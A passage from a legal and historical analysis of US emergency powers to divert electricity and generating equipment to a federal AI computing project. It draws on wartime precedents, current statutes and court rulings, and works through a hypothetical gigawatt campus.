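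The government mainly argued that Congress had never authorized the taking. It accepted that the Secretary could requisition a power plant's product, but denied that this let him take water from a third party to help the plant produce more. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, rejected this argument. He wrote that the Secretary had taken what the country needed in wartime, and that nobody had questioned his authority "until the time comes to pay for what it has had". Holmes found sufficient authority in section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916, which let the President, in wartime, place an obligatory order with a company for the kind of product it usually made.

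The government also argued that it had taken nothing and had only regulated the power company's choice of customers, and that wartime regulation of industry does not normally require compensation. Holmes answered that the government could direct the power to particular customers only because it had first taken the power. The taking was for public use even though private companies received the electricity, because the government had chosen them for their war work.

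The government's third argument was that the Secretary had in effect revoked the federal license needed to draw water from the river. Holmes rejected this too, because the Secretary had recognized the power company's rights and promised to pay for what he took.

Holmes, writing for the Court, distinguished the paper company, which was entitled to payment, from the buyer in *Omnia*, which got nothing after the government frustrated its steel contract in the same war. The steel buyer had only a contract with the mill whose output the government took, while the paper company owned its water right as fully as the power company owned the rest.

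A data center that buys electricity under an ordinary utility contract resembles the steel buyer, and would have a weak claim if the government directed the utility's power elsewhere. A data center that owned a power plant, or a property right in part of one, would be closer to the paper company. The government would then probably have to pay for any output it requisitioned, even if it sent the electricity to a private contractor running the government AI project.

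### The factory closures of January 1918

Coal was also short that winter. Eastern railroads were so congested that coal could not reach its users, and ships bound for Europe waited in port for fuel. On January 17, 1918, Fuel Administrator Harry Garfield ordered most factories east of the Mississippi to stop burning fuel, or using power made from it, for five days. He also told them to close on Mondays until late March, but dropped this requirement in February.

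Garfield acted under the Lever Act of 1917, which gave the President wide control over food and fuel. His order directed coal suppliers to serve certain users first, including railroads, households, hospitals, military camps, public utilities, ships and the government itself. A government contract alone did not give a factory this priority, although officials exempted some war plants from the closures.

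The fuel order and the Niagara requisition dealt with shortages in opposite ways. At Niagara, officials knew which user would lose power and which would gain it, and they could specify the amounts. With the fuel order, Garfield cut off thousands of factories without first comparing their value to the war, because he needed results within days. A federal official facing a sudden grid emergency would be under the same pressure to use a crude rule.

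### Aluminum and the southeastern drought

President Roosevelt began planning for electricity shortages well before the United States entered the Second World War. In June 1940, he asked the Federal Power Commission to work out how much power defense orders would require (Roosevelt 1940, *Letter on Electric Power in the Event of War Emergency*). In January 1941, he set up the Office of Production Management, which led defense production for the next year, according to the *Minutes of the Council of the Office of Production Management*. The War Production Board took over in January 1942.

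Aluminum for aircraft caused much of the new demand for electricity. Producing one ton took 20,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh), according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). Officials expected factories to produce 327 million pounds of new aluminum in the second half of 1941, while the military wanted 400 million. At that rate, producing even the smaller amount would have required about 740 MW of continuous power.

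Some of the smelters were in the Southeast, which depended on hydropower and had a drought in 1941. Time magazine reported that the Federal Power Commission and Commonwealth & Southern, a large utility company, were working out a rationing system to start on June 16. Atlanta stopped playing night baseball, and many towns dimmed their streets. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes warned that the country already had a power shortage and that a greater one was coming. When the drought continued into the autumn, the Office of Production Management made cuts to civilian use compulsory so that the aluminum plants could keep running.

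The Federal Power Commission used section 202(c) to tell utilities whom to supply, as in its 1941 orders for a war furnace and aluminum plants. Until Congress declared war that December, the Commission had to rely on the section's emergency provision. After that, it could use the wartime provision.

The Commission could connect systems and order deliveries under section 202(c), while the production agency restricted consumption under its power over defense priorities. This division supports the narrow reading of section 202(c), which holds that the section does not let officials cut off a final user. The evidence is not conclusive, because the government may have preferred to put all wartime rationing under one agency.

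Utilities also shared power voluntarily. In 1941, eleven companies formed the Southwest Power Pool, now a grid operator, to supply an aluminum plant in Arkansas. Texas utilities linked their systems to send spare power to war industries on the Gulf Coast, and that network later became part of ERCOT's grid. Pooling worked because neighboring systems often had spare capacity at different times, so a war plant could draw on several of them without any utility having to cut off its customers.

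### Which users came first

The War Production Board grouped its orders by letter. According to its *Priorities Orders in Force* (1942), M orders controlled the distribution of materials, P orders gave companies preference ratings, E orders controlled equipment, and L orders limited the production of particular goods. By June 1943, a separate U series covered utilities, according to the board's *Priorities* (1943).

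Niagara was again among the first places to need special treatment. The Federal Register (1942) lists a board order on electric power in the Niagara area, issued that March, 24 years after the paper mill lost its water.

The least selective measure was year-round daylight saving time, known as "war time", which began on February 9, 1942. Time magazine reported that supporters expected it to free 736 million kWh a year for war plants. That averages only about 84 MW over the year, but the savings came in the early evening, when demand peaked and utilities had the least spare capacity. In its report on 1944, the War Production Board estimated that returning to standard time would probably require 1,000 MW of new generating capacity and an additional million tons of coal a year.

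Existing users had an advantage over new ones. The board reported no important shortage of electricity in 1944, but meters and small transformers were scarce, so it had to allocate some new connections. Utilities connected about 125,000 farms that year, up from 100,000 in 1943, and gave first preference to dairies and other farms where electricity would directly increase food production.

In its rules for farms, the board compared applicants by weighing what each would contribute to the war against the scarce equipment it would use. A local agricultural board had to certify that the connection would substantially increase farm production or save farm labor. The rules also limited the copper in the lines to the farm, with a ceiling of 30 pounds per customer for the final section. A federal agency could apply a similar test to data centers waiting for grid connections.

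Separate rules covered connections for irrigation pumps, buildings under construction, temporary businesses and certain government agencies. Within about a week of Germany's surrender, the board revoked these rules and its limits on deliveries of small transformers and household meters, according to the Federal Register (1945).

War plants did not always have priority over homes. During cold spells in 1944, gas suppliers in the Appalachian area had to reduce deliveries to important war plants on a few days. The War Production Board cited protecting essential civilian uses as one of its reasons for continuing to allocate gas service.

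### Moving coal to those without an alternative

In January 1945 the Solid Fuels Administration for War, the agency in charge of coal, did not have enough household coal from one mining district to supply everyone who used it. It barred mines from shipping the larger sizes to retail dealers in eight midwestern states, to save the coal for areas where other solid fuels were not plentiful (Federal Register, 1945). It offered to help the midwestern dealers find substitutes, as far as the coal supply allowed.

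The same order protected suppliers from damages for breaches of contract that resulted "directly or indirectly" from obeying the order. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which protects turbine makers today, uses nearly the same words.

The agency withheld coal from users who could manage without it. The 2026 backup-generation orders follow similar reasoning. Both consider how easily a user can find a substitute, not the value of its work. By that test alone, a federal AI site with generators would rank as low as a private data center with generators.

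### The lighting ban of 1945

The board at first asked businesses to save electricity voluntarily. It recommended that they light signs and shop windows for only two hours a day, then relaxed this to the period from dusk to 10 p.m., according to *Sign and Show Window Lighting Period*, a notice from the utility Utah Power & Light.

Coal production fell sharply in December 1944, during an unusually cold winter, and the shortage threatened the supply of electricity. On January 15, 1945, the board issued Utilities Order U-9, which banned certain uses of electricity from February 1. The text in the Federal Register covers:

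- outdoor advertising and decorative lighting
- most outdoor display lighting
- shop-window lighting, unless the shop needed it to light the interior
- lighting of more than 60 watts on a marquee
- street lighting beyond what local authorities considered necessary for safety
- most outdoor signs, with exceptions for hospitals, transport, police and similar services

Order U-9 applied directly to final users, including businesses, local governments and federal agencies. If a user broke the rules, the utility had to warn it, first informally and then in writing, with a copy to the board. The board could then direct the utility to disconnect the user and set the conditions for restoring service. Willful violations were also a crime.

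This is the clearest wartime example of the federal government claiming the power to disconnect a retail electricity customer. But the board could disconnect only users that broke the ban, which covered uses that few people would call essential. The ban did not give one factory priority over another or reserve the saved electricity for anyone.

The board could exempt areas where reducing lighting would not save scarce fuel. A region supplied by hydropower might qualify, because turning off signs there would not save coal for places that were short of it.

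Compliance is hard to judge because the best evidence comes from the officials in charge. According to the La Crosse Public Library Archives' *Blackouts and Brownouts*, the director of the Office of War Utilities said the five million affected customers had cooperated "virtually 100 per cent". Yet an inspector in Elizabeth, New Jersey, called compliance on the first night "disgraceful". A furniture store owner in the Bronx was fined just $2 for lighting six lamps in his window.

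The board lifted the ban on V-E Day, May 8, 1945, and the director estimated that it had saved 500,000 tons of coal. Utilities burned almost 75 million tons that year, or about 20 million over a period as long as the ban, so the lighting restrictions saved perhaps 2.5% of their coal. This saving was useful in an acute shortage but would not have supplied a large new industry.

### Turbines, generators and transformers

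The board controlled new generating equipment much more tightly than the use of electricity. Its main tool was General Scheduling Order M-293, which let it freeze a manufacturer's shipping schedule. The manufacturer could not then rearrange its deliveries simply because another customer offered more money.

The January 1945 version of the order's table for power equipment, as printed in the Federal Register, includes:

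- steam turbine generators for use on land
- generators driven by water, steam or gas turbines
- large diesel and natural gas engines
- boilers
- switchgear and transformers

The freezes lasted from about five months to a year, depending on the product. They therefore covered much of the time a large machine spent in the factory, and buyers with places in the schedule knew roughly when to expect delivery.

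The board claimed even more control over parts for internal combustion engines. A direction of January 16, 1945, let it change any manufacturer's schedule, set aside a share of its output, or make it ship parts in place of complete engines. The board could also move a customer's order from one manufacturer to another. Today's rated orders do not go that far. The board wanted these powers because engines already in service urgently needed spare parts, and it was willing to delay new engines to supply them.

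For some goods, the board stopped sales to buyers without a high enough rating. For 90 days from January 16, 1945, manufacturers could ship fan-driven heaters for factories and other buildings only on orders rated AA-2X or higher. Other buyers had to wait until the 90 days were over, even if they had valid contracts.

Warships and merchant ships took a large share of the country's turbine production. According to the War Production Board, factories made 1,636 turbines for ship propulsion in 1944, with a combined capacity of 18 million horsepower (about 13.4 GW). That was about half the average output of all the country's power plants that year, which produced 231 billion kWh, or 26.3 GW on average. Utilities that wanted turbines for new power plants had to compete with the ship turbine program for steel castings, forgings and other parts.

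The War Production Board also decided which power plants utilities could expand. Its *Utilities Order U-1* restricted the materials that utilities could use for minor and major plant additions. A utility with the land and money for a new power station still needed the board's permission to use enough steel and copper to build it. The order also limited utilities' inventories and required them to clear some purchases with regional engineers, as part of a system for redistributing existing stocks.

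In April 1942 the board also issued a limitation order on used steam boilers and electric generating equipment, according to the Federal Register (1942), so buyers could not get around the controls by buying secondhand. If a government today controlled only new turbines, developers could avoid the restrictions by bidding for used machines or buying them from canceled projects.

The controls on power equipment and ship components seem to have worked reasonably well by 1944. The board credited its scheduling order with helping the flow of critical components and reported that it had met its programs overall, except for a few items. It was judging its own performance, but its report also describes in detail the remaining shortages of items including pumps and engine castings.

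### How much compulsion achieved

Increased generation supplied most of the additional electricity for the Second World War. Annual output rose by more than three-quarters between 1939 and 1944, or slightly more than 100 billion kWh. Utilities had mostly finished their wartime expansion by 1943. The board approved more capacity in 1944, mainly so that utilities could shut down and repair equipment that had run too hard for several years.

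The compulsory savings with published estimates were far smaller:

| Source of electricity | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Growth in annual generation, 1939–1944 | More than 100 billion kWh a year |
| Year-round daylight time | 0.7 to 2 billion kWh a year |
| Lighting ban, February–May 1945 | 1 billion kWh in total |

The higher daylight figure and the lighting figure are rough conversions from the coal that officials claimed to have saved, at about 2,000 kWh per ton. That rate is based on coal's share of electricity production at the time. Even if the true amounts were twice as large, they would be small compared with the growth in generation.

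The comparison leaves out some of the most important effects of compulsion. The 1941 cuts in the Southeast helped particular aluminum plants when new generators could not arrive soon enough. Pooling is also missing from the table, because sharing power between regions may relieve a shortage without increasing the national total. Much of the new capacity also depended on federal control of equipment. Without preference ratings and controlled schedules, a power station for a war plant might have waited behind one for a less urgent customer.

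The government also freed electricity when its own needs changed. According to the War Production Board, large cuts in aluminum production released substantial power for other users in 1944. Officials could get this power by reducing a military program that had become less urgent, rather than by taking it from civilians.

The wartime record suggests that a government AI project should use compulsion first to get equipment and a grid connection, and restrict other users only while new capacity is being built. But wartime officials had several years of very high military spending in which to build power stations, and an AI project might need electricity sooner. In that case Niagara is the better model, because the War Department redirected existing power there within weeks, although this affected only a few users and the Supreme Court later required compensation.

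### What remains of the wartime laws

Officials relied on several laws to allocate electricity and equipment, and not all of them survive:

| Law | Wartime use | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Defense Act of 1916, section 120 | Niagara requisition | Replaced by a similar power in military law |
| Lever Act of 1917 | Factory closures of January 1918 | Expired after the First World War |
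| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Deliveries to aluminum plants and a war furnace | In force |
| Public Law 671 of 1940, as amended in 1941 and 1942 | Preference ratings, frozen schedules and limits on use | General allocation power lapsed in 1947 |
| Daylight saving act of 1942 | Year-round daylight time | Ended in 1945 |

The War Production Board cited Public Law 671 and its amendments as authority for its orders, including a December 1942 order in the Federal Register. The second of those amendments was the Second War Powers Act of 1942. When defense needs caused a shortage, the amended law let the President allocate materials and facilities as he considered necessary or appropriate in the public interest and to promote the national defense. Congress reused much of this language in Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950.

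The Supreme Court read the wartime allocation power broadly. In *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), it upheld an order that stopped fuel oil deliveries to a dealer who had broken the rationing rules, reasoning that the power to allocate a scarce material included the power to keep it from someone who would distribute it improperly. A government lawyer could cite the case and the lighting ban to argue that Congress knew in 1950 that "allocate" could include controlling what final users received.

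The lighting ban is weaker evidence that electricity itself counts as a material under Title I. The board justified the ban as a way to save scarce coal and other fuels, which are clearly materials. The government could not rely on that reasoning if a modern shortage came from overloaded power lines.

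## Other emergency powers: grid attacks, plant seizure and inherent authority

An administration that could not meet the conditions of section 202(c) or Title I might look for another way to divert electricity or equipment. The U.S. Congress' *FAST Act* (2015) gave the Energy Secretary a separate power over the grid for attacks and solar storms, and parts of the wartime power to take over factories are still in force. The President might also claim authority to act without a statute.

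### Attacks and solar storms

The newer power is section 215A of the Federal Power Act. It lets the Energy Secretary order "emergency measures" once the President has identified a grid security emergency in writing. Under the definition in the U.S. Code, one of these events must have happened or be about to happen:

- a cyberattack or other malicious act using electronic communication
- an attack with an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics
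- a geomagnetic storm, in which activity on the sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field
- a direct physical attack on critical grid infrastructure

The event must also seriously harm the reliability of that infrastructure.

A shortage alone does not meet this definition, however severe. Section 202(c) ends its list of causes with "other causes", but section 215A has no such catch-all, so a heat wave, a series of plant closures or rapid growth in AI demand would not count. If a cyberattack shut down several power plants and left a region short of electricity, the President could declare an emergency because of the attack. He might also argue that a strained grid is more likely to be attacked, but he would need evidence that an attack was imminent.

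Section 215A is broader than section 202(c) in one respect, because an order can apply to "any owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, meaning parts of the high-voltage system whose loss would harm national security, the economy or public health. A data center that draws power directly from transmission lines is a user in the ordinary sense. The Secretary could therefore plausibly order it to reduce its load, which section 202(c) does not clearly allow. But when the Department of Energy published its procedures for these orders in the Federal Register (2018), it expected most recipients to be companies that transmit and control bulk power.

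The Secretary must judge the measures necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability. Suppose a substation has two 300 MW transformers and serves a weapons laboratory that draws 100 MW and a private data center that draws 400 MW. If attackers destroy one transformer, the Secretary could order the data center to cut its draw to 200 MW to keep the other from overloading. If the laboratory then asked for another 100 MW to train a larger AI model, the Secretary would have trouble ordering a deeper cut, because shifting power to the laboratory would not make the transformer any safer.

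Each order lasts up to 15 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 15 days at a time, but only with a new written determination from the President. Controlling a data center's load for 90 days would take six orders and six determinations. The Department describes section 215A as a supplement to section 202(c), so officials could use section 215A for the immediate response to an attack, then section 202(c) if a shortage continued while crews replaced damaged equipment.

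### Lines that serve critical defense facilities

Section 215A also protects outside electrical equipment that serves a designated critical defense facility. That equipment can include local distribution lines, which the ordinary category of critical infrastructure excludes. If the Secretary designated a federal AI site, he could protect the whole route from the transmission system to the site's meter.

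If the Secretary orders a utility to take emergency measures on the lines that serve designated facilities, the owners or operators of those facilities must pay the full additional cost. A weapons laboratory, for example, would pay for the extra crews and equipment its utility needed to keep it supplied.

For other critical infrastructure, FERC must give owners, operators and users a way to recover substantial, prudently incurred costs that they cannot recover through regulated rates or market prices. A data center that counted as a user could ask to recover the cost of diesel for its backup generators. It is less clear whether lost computing revenue would be a cost of complying with the order.

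The designation does not affect the site's electricity supply until the President identifies a grid security emergency. Even then, it does not automatically give the site priority over a hospital on the same circuit.

### What remains of the power to take plants

Title II of the Defense Production Act once let the President requisition equipment for national defense if the need was immediate and he had exhausted other ways of getting it. That power could have applied to a gas turbine already running at a private data center, but Congress let the title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The remaining seizure laws deal mainly with producing goods for the military.

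Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, as published on govinfo, lets the President place compulsory orders even without a war or an emergency. The orders can cover articles or materials that Congress has authorized "exclusively for the use of the armed forces", or for the Atomic Energy Commission. The company must give the order the priority he sets. If it refuses or fails to do so, or does not deliver as required, the government can take over its plant and run it to produce the goods, paying a fair rental. Willful refusal is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act.

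The word "exclusively" would rule out much of what a government AI project might want. Turbines for a military computing site could qualify, but those for a campus shared with commercial tenants probably could not. The Energy Department now does the commission's nuclear weapons work, so a weapons laboratory would have a good claim. A general science campus would have to show that its work continued one of the commission's functions.

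Before placing an order above $25 million, which a few large turbines could exceed, the President must also notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. The statute lets either house block the order during that time. The Supreme Court held such one-house vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so a court would have to decide whether the waiting period still applies without the veto.

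In January 1991, when the Defense Production Act had lapsed and the Gulf War was about to begin, President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place these orders. Section 18 could serve as a fallback again if the Act lapses in December 2026, but only for projects that meet the section's narrower test.

Section 4882 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which replaced the law Justice Holmes relied on in the Niagara case, applies during war or when war is imminent. According to govinfo, the President can use any department to order "necessary products or materials" that a company makes or could make. If the company refuses, the government can seize a plant that makes, or could readily be converted to make, arms or necessary supplies for the armed forces. It must pay fair compensation for the goods and fair rental for the plant.

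An older naval law, section 82 of Title 50, applies only in time of war. It covers ships, aircraft and war material, which includes everything required to produce them. The text on govinfo includes "engine works" in its definition of a factory. One clause lets the President requisition a factory even if the owner has not refused an order.

### A power station and a turbine factory

The three laws would apply differently to a private data center's power station and a turbine factory:

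| Law | When it applies | Data center's power station | Turbine factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | Peace or war | Doubtful | Covered for military or nuclear weapons orders |
| Title 10, section 4882 | War, or when war is imminent | Probably covered for a military need | Covered for a military need |
| Title 50, section 82 | War | Unlikely, unless it powers production of ships or aircraft | Covered if it can make engines or parts for them |

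It is doubtful that section 18 covers the power station, because electricity may not be an "article" or "material". The government has a better argument under section 4882, since Holmes found that the earlier law authorized the requisition of a power company's electricity. In wartime, the government could order the station's output for a military AI site. It would be hard to show that a civilian research project's electricity was a necessary supply for the armed forces.

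Section 82 fits a turbine factory more easily because the factory makes physical goods to order. Some of the gas turbines that data centers buy are adapted from jet engines, so their manufacturers may be equipped to make engines for aircraft or ships. Section 82 would cover such a company if it refused a wartime Navy order. But if the company accepted the government's orders, the government would have little reason to seize the factory, and it can already get most of the same result with a priority rating.

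These laws let the government obtain new goods or take over the places that produce them, but they do not clearly let it remove a turbine from a private power station and install it elsewhere. To do that, the government might have to buy the turbine or use ordinary eminent domain, its power to take property for public use. An agency would need money to pay for the turbine and authority from Congress to acquire it.

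The type of control also affects whether the government must pay compensation. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court required payment to a company whose mine the government had seized to prevent a wartime strike. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), it denied payment to owners of gold mines that the War Production Board had closed to free labor and equipment for more essential work. The government had not taken possession of those mines or used them. If the government seized and ran a data center's power station, it would probably have to pay, but it might not have to pay for a wartime order that only made the data center shut down.

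### The steel seizure of 1952

President Truman tried to take over factories without relying on any of these statutes. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before a planned national steelworkers' strike, so that weapons production could continue. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next day, but Congress neither approved nor ended it.

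The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of section 18 or Title II, both then in force, and called the Title II procedure too slow for the crisis. It relied instead on the President's general executive power and his role as commander in chief. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided on June 2, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

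Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which described three situations:

1. The President acts with Congress's express or implied approval, and his power is at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President and Congress may share authority, and the result may depend on events as much as on legal theory.
3. The President acts against Congress's express or implied will. He can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject.

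Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had passed several laws on seizing property, and Truman had followed none of them. Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to let the government seize plants in labor disputes. Jackson denied that commanding the armed forces made the President commander of the country's industry.

### Diverting electricity without a statute

If a President, without citing a statute, ordered a Virginia utility to disconnect a private data center and give its power to a federal AI site, the order would probably fall in Jackson's third category. This is because Congress has attached conditions to the executive's emergency powers over electricity, left retail service mainly to the states, and let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire. A valid order under section 202(c), section 215A or Title I would fall in the first category.

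Congress's reluctance may date back to the First World War, when the War Industries Board asked it to give the President central control over existing electric infrastructure. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, a bill followed in 1918, but Congress did not pass it. A bill that failed more than a century ago is weak evidence by itself, but the narrower emergency power that Congress enacted in 1935 strengthens it.

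The government could argue that the second category applies because Congress had not anticipated a race to build powerful AI and so had neither granted nor denied this power. But although the technology is new, Congress has legislated for wartime shortages before, and the President could ask it for another law. His constitutional argument would be stronger if he needed the electricity to repel an attack already under way, but a long research program leaves Congress time to act.

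### The tariff ruling and energy laws

A President who cites a statute must also show that it grants the power he wants. President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the power to "regulate" imports in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act did not authorize the tariffs.

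Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. They refused to exempt emergency laws and quoted Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation and did not join that part of the opinion. Lower courts therefore have no majority ruling that the doctrine applies to every emergency power. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now appears "more tenuous".

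The part of the opinion that all six justices joined may matter more for section 202(c). In that part, the justices noted that the 1977 law lists nine kinds of action without mentioning tariffs, although Congress names tariffs or duties when it authorizes them elsewhere. Section 202(c) lists five measures and does not mention disconnecting or rationing users. Reading it the same way would support the narrower interpretation without relying on the major questions doctrine.

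Title I is a stronger legal basis than the 1977 law because Congress used the word "allocate" and let the President set the conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the 1977 law from a trade law that plainly gives the President sweeping discretion and expressly mentions duties. A government lawyer could compare Title I to that trade law, but the comparison would not settle whether Title I covers electricity or a general AI program.

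The six justices also treated the lack of earlier presidential tariffs under the 1977 Act as strong evidence against the claimed power. The government has stronger historical precedents for electricity, including the Niagara requisition and the lighting ban of 1945. The Court refused to extend wartime tariff precedents through several later laws to the 1977 Act. Title I is closer to its wartime history because it borrows directly from the allocation law of the Second World War, but section 202(c) does not come from that law.

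The size of the diversion would also affect a major questions argument. Diverting 500 MW for 90 days would take 1.08 million MWh, worth $54 million at an assumed price of $50 per MWh. The data center's losses could be much larger, but would probably be well below the nearly $50 billion at stake in a pandemic eviction case that Roberts cited. A federal plan to ration electricity among all large data centers would be much more likely to trigger the doctrine.

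### Why a president might still get his way

Judges have often deferred to the government in wartime. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld wartime price controls and a procedure that kept courts from suspending them while a challenge was pending. Even in peacetime, the Court has given great weight to military needs. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it lifted limits on Navy sonar training that lower courts had imposed to protect whales. A government lawyer could argue that judges are no better placed to decide how much computing a weapons program needs than how the Navy should train.

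Presidents have also won in court without full statutory support. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let the President suspend private claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed American hostages. No statute specifically authorized this, but Congress had long accepted similar settlements. The tariff ruling called that decision "exceedingly narrow", and the case concerned foreign affairs more directly than a domestic electricity order would.

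These cases support deference to the government's factual judgments more than to its claims of legal authority. A court might accept the Secretary's judgment that a laboratory needs 200 MW, yet decide for itself whether Congress authorized him to take that electricity from someone else. Congress had authorized the price controls in *Yakus*. In *Youngstown*, the Court refused to let the President act without Congress's authorization, even during a war.

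The government may benefit more from delay, since even its eventual losses have often come after it got what it wanted:

| Dispute | Government acted | Ruling against it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niagara water | December 1917 | January 1931 | 13 years |
| Steel mills | April 8, 1952 | June 2, 1952 | 55 days |
| Emergency tariffs | From February 2025 | February 20, 2026 | About a year |
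| First Campbell order | May 23, 2025 | September 11, 2026 | Nearly 16 months |

The government collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs while they were in effect, according to The Regulatory Review. Unlike that money, electricity that a federal computing site has already used cannot be returned.

A private data center could ask a court to block an order at once. In the steel case, a district judge blocked the seizure after three weeks, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills until the Supreme Court ruled. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that the companies should sue for damages later, because earlier cases made it doubtful that owners could recover for an unlawful seizure. A data center could cite the same doubt when asking for quick relief.

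An order that cited no statute would also be harder to carry out. A utility has some legal protection when it obeys a formal order under section 202(c), section 215A or Title I. If it cut off a customer only because the President told it to, it would risk a lawsuit and penalties from state regulators, so it might wait for a court to decide. The President would therefore have practical reasons to cite a statute even if his legal argument was weak.

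Delay in court helps the government most when it needs electricity for only a few days or weeks. A court could order the power cut off before a long AI training run finished. The government might keep more of what it gained if it took equipment instead. A judge could be reluctant to make it dismantle a turbine that already powered a federal site, and might award the private buyer money.

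## A worked case: one gigawatt for a federal AI campus

In this hypothetical case, the Department of Energy has built an AI campus on its own land, with computers that need 1 GW around the clock. Nuclear weapons work will use 250 MW, and the other 750 MW will train a general scientific model. A private AI campus of the same size already draws from the same regional grid, which has no spare power for the federal one.

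The government could try to get its gigawatt from four sources: the grid power flowing to the private campus, the output of a power plant the private company owns, turbines the company has ordered, and turbines it has received but not installed. The case assumes that Congress extends Title I beyond December 11, 2026.

### AI campuses planned on federal land

The closest real project is at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. On July 20, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center there. Private developers plan larger campuses at two former uranium enrichment plants:

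| Site | Data center | Planned power supply | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | About 2 GW on site, from gas at first and nuclear later | Lease under negotiation |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Complete in 2031 or 2032 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | 10 GW, including 9.2 GW of gas generation | Construction due to begin in 2026 |

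The Ohio figures come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). For Paducah, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the completion date, while POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* gives 2032.

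None of the three is clearly a government AI project. Private companies will fund and run the Paducah campus, and in July its developer was still discussing the space with commercial partners, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026). The Energy Department says only that the Ohio data center "could have dedicated support" for research, including national security work. The hypothetical campus has a better claim to federal priority because the government runs it and uses its computers.

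A campus on federal land must still follow the ordinary rules for getting power. The Paducah developers had to arrange their own grid connection, a local cooperative will sell them electricity at retail, and Kentucky's utility commission must approve the power service agreement.

These projects also take years. NNSA (2025) asked for Savannah River proposals on September 30, 2025, almost ten months before it chose a developer. The federal project competes with many private ones. *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026) counts 12 data center projects in the river basin, including campuses for OpenAI, Google and Meta. Together they would need about 6,325 MW, and the federal site's 1 GW is roughly 16% of that.

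### Grid power flowing to the private campus

One gigawatt for 90 days is 2,160 gigawatt-hours. The government has its best chance of getting that much grid power if the federal campus is already running when a real shortage begins and its utility is about to cut it off. The Energy Secretary could then use section 202(c) to order the utility to keep delivering power.

The Secretary would have to show an emergency under the Michigan test. He could sign the order within hours, but if it might conflict with environmental law, it could last only up to 90 days at a time. The utility would still choose whom to cut off, and a single customer drawing 1 GW would be an obvious choice. The private company would probably deny that there was an emergency and argue that the Secretary had in effect disconnected a final user.

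If the grid can serve everyone except the new campus, section 202(c) is unlikely to work. Title I is then the better route, but mainly for the 250 MW of weapons work, which the Defense Secretary can find necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. NNSA would first try a rated contract for the electricity. The Department of Energy's internal rules require NNSA to notify the department's energy security office, CESER, five business days before it rates an energy purchase.

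If the rated contract did not produce enough power, the Energy Secretary could sign a directive telling the utility to supply the weapons work. Planning the directive would probably take weeks. The private company could argue that Title I does not cover electricity, or that the directive broke the Energy Department's own ban on retail rationing. Even if the government won, it would get only 540 GWh over 90 days, a quarter of what the campus needs.

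### The private campus's own power plant

Now suppose the private campus runs on its own 1.2 GW gas plant, which leaves 200 MW to spare when every unit is working. That margin is realistic, since the Paducah plan has 2 GW of gas generation for a 1.8 GW campus.

In a grid emergency, the Secretary could use section 202(c) to order the plant's owner to run it at full output and deliver the spare 200 MW to the grid. Over 90 days that would supply 432 GWh without interrupting any computing. If the emergency were real, the owner's objection would be weak, because the statute covers both generation and delivery.

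Taking the other 1 GW would shut down the private campus. The owner could argue that this was a requisition, which section 202(c) does not mention, and could cite the Niagara case to demand compensation. If the country were at war or war were imminent, the government could use the military procurement law to requisition power for the weapons work, but it would have to pay.

The order could take effect within hours only if the plant had a connection able to send that much power to the grid. A company that built the plant only for its own campus may have no such connection, and its utility could need months or years to provide one.

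### Turbines on order

The federal campus could build its own power plant instead, but new gas turbines are scarce. In July 2026 the manufacturer GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 delivery (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By late October its orders and reservations had grown from 116 to 122 GW (Zonebourse, *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*). In December its chief executive said it was selling slots for 2030 and 2031, and several for 2032 (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*). An ordinary buyer would therefore wait roughly three to six years.

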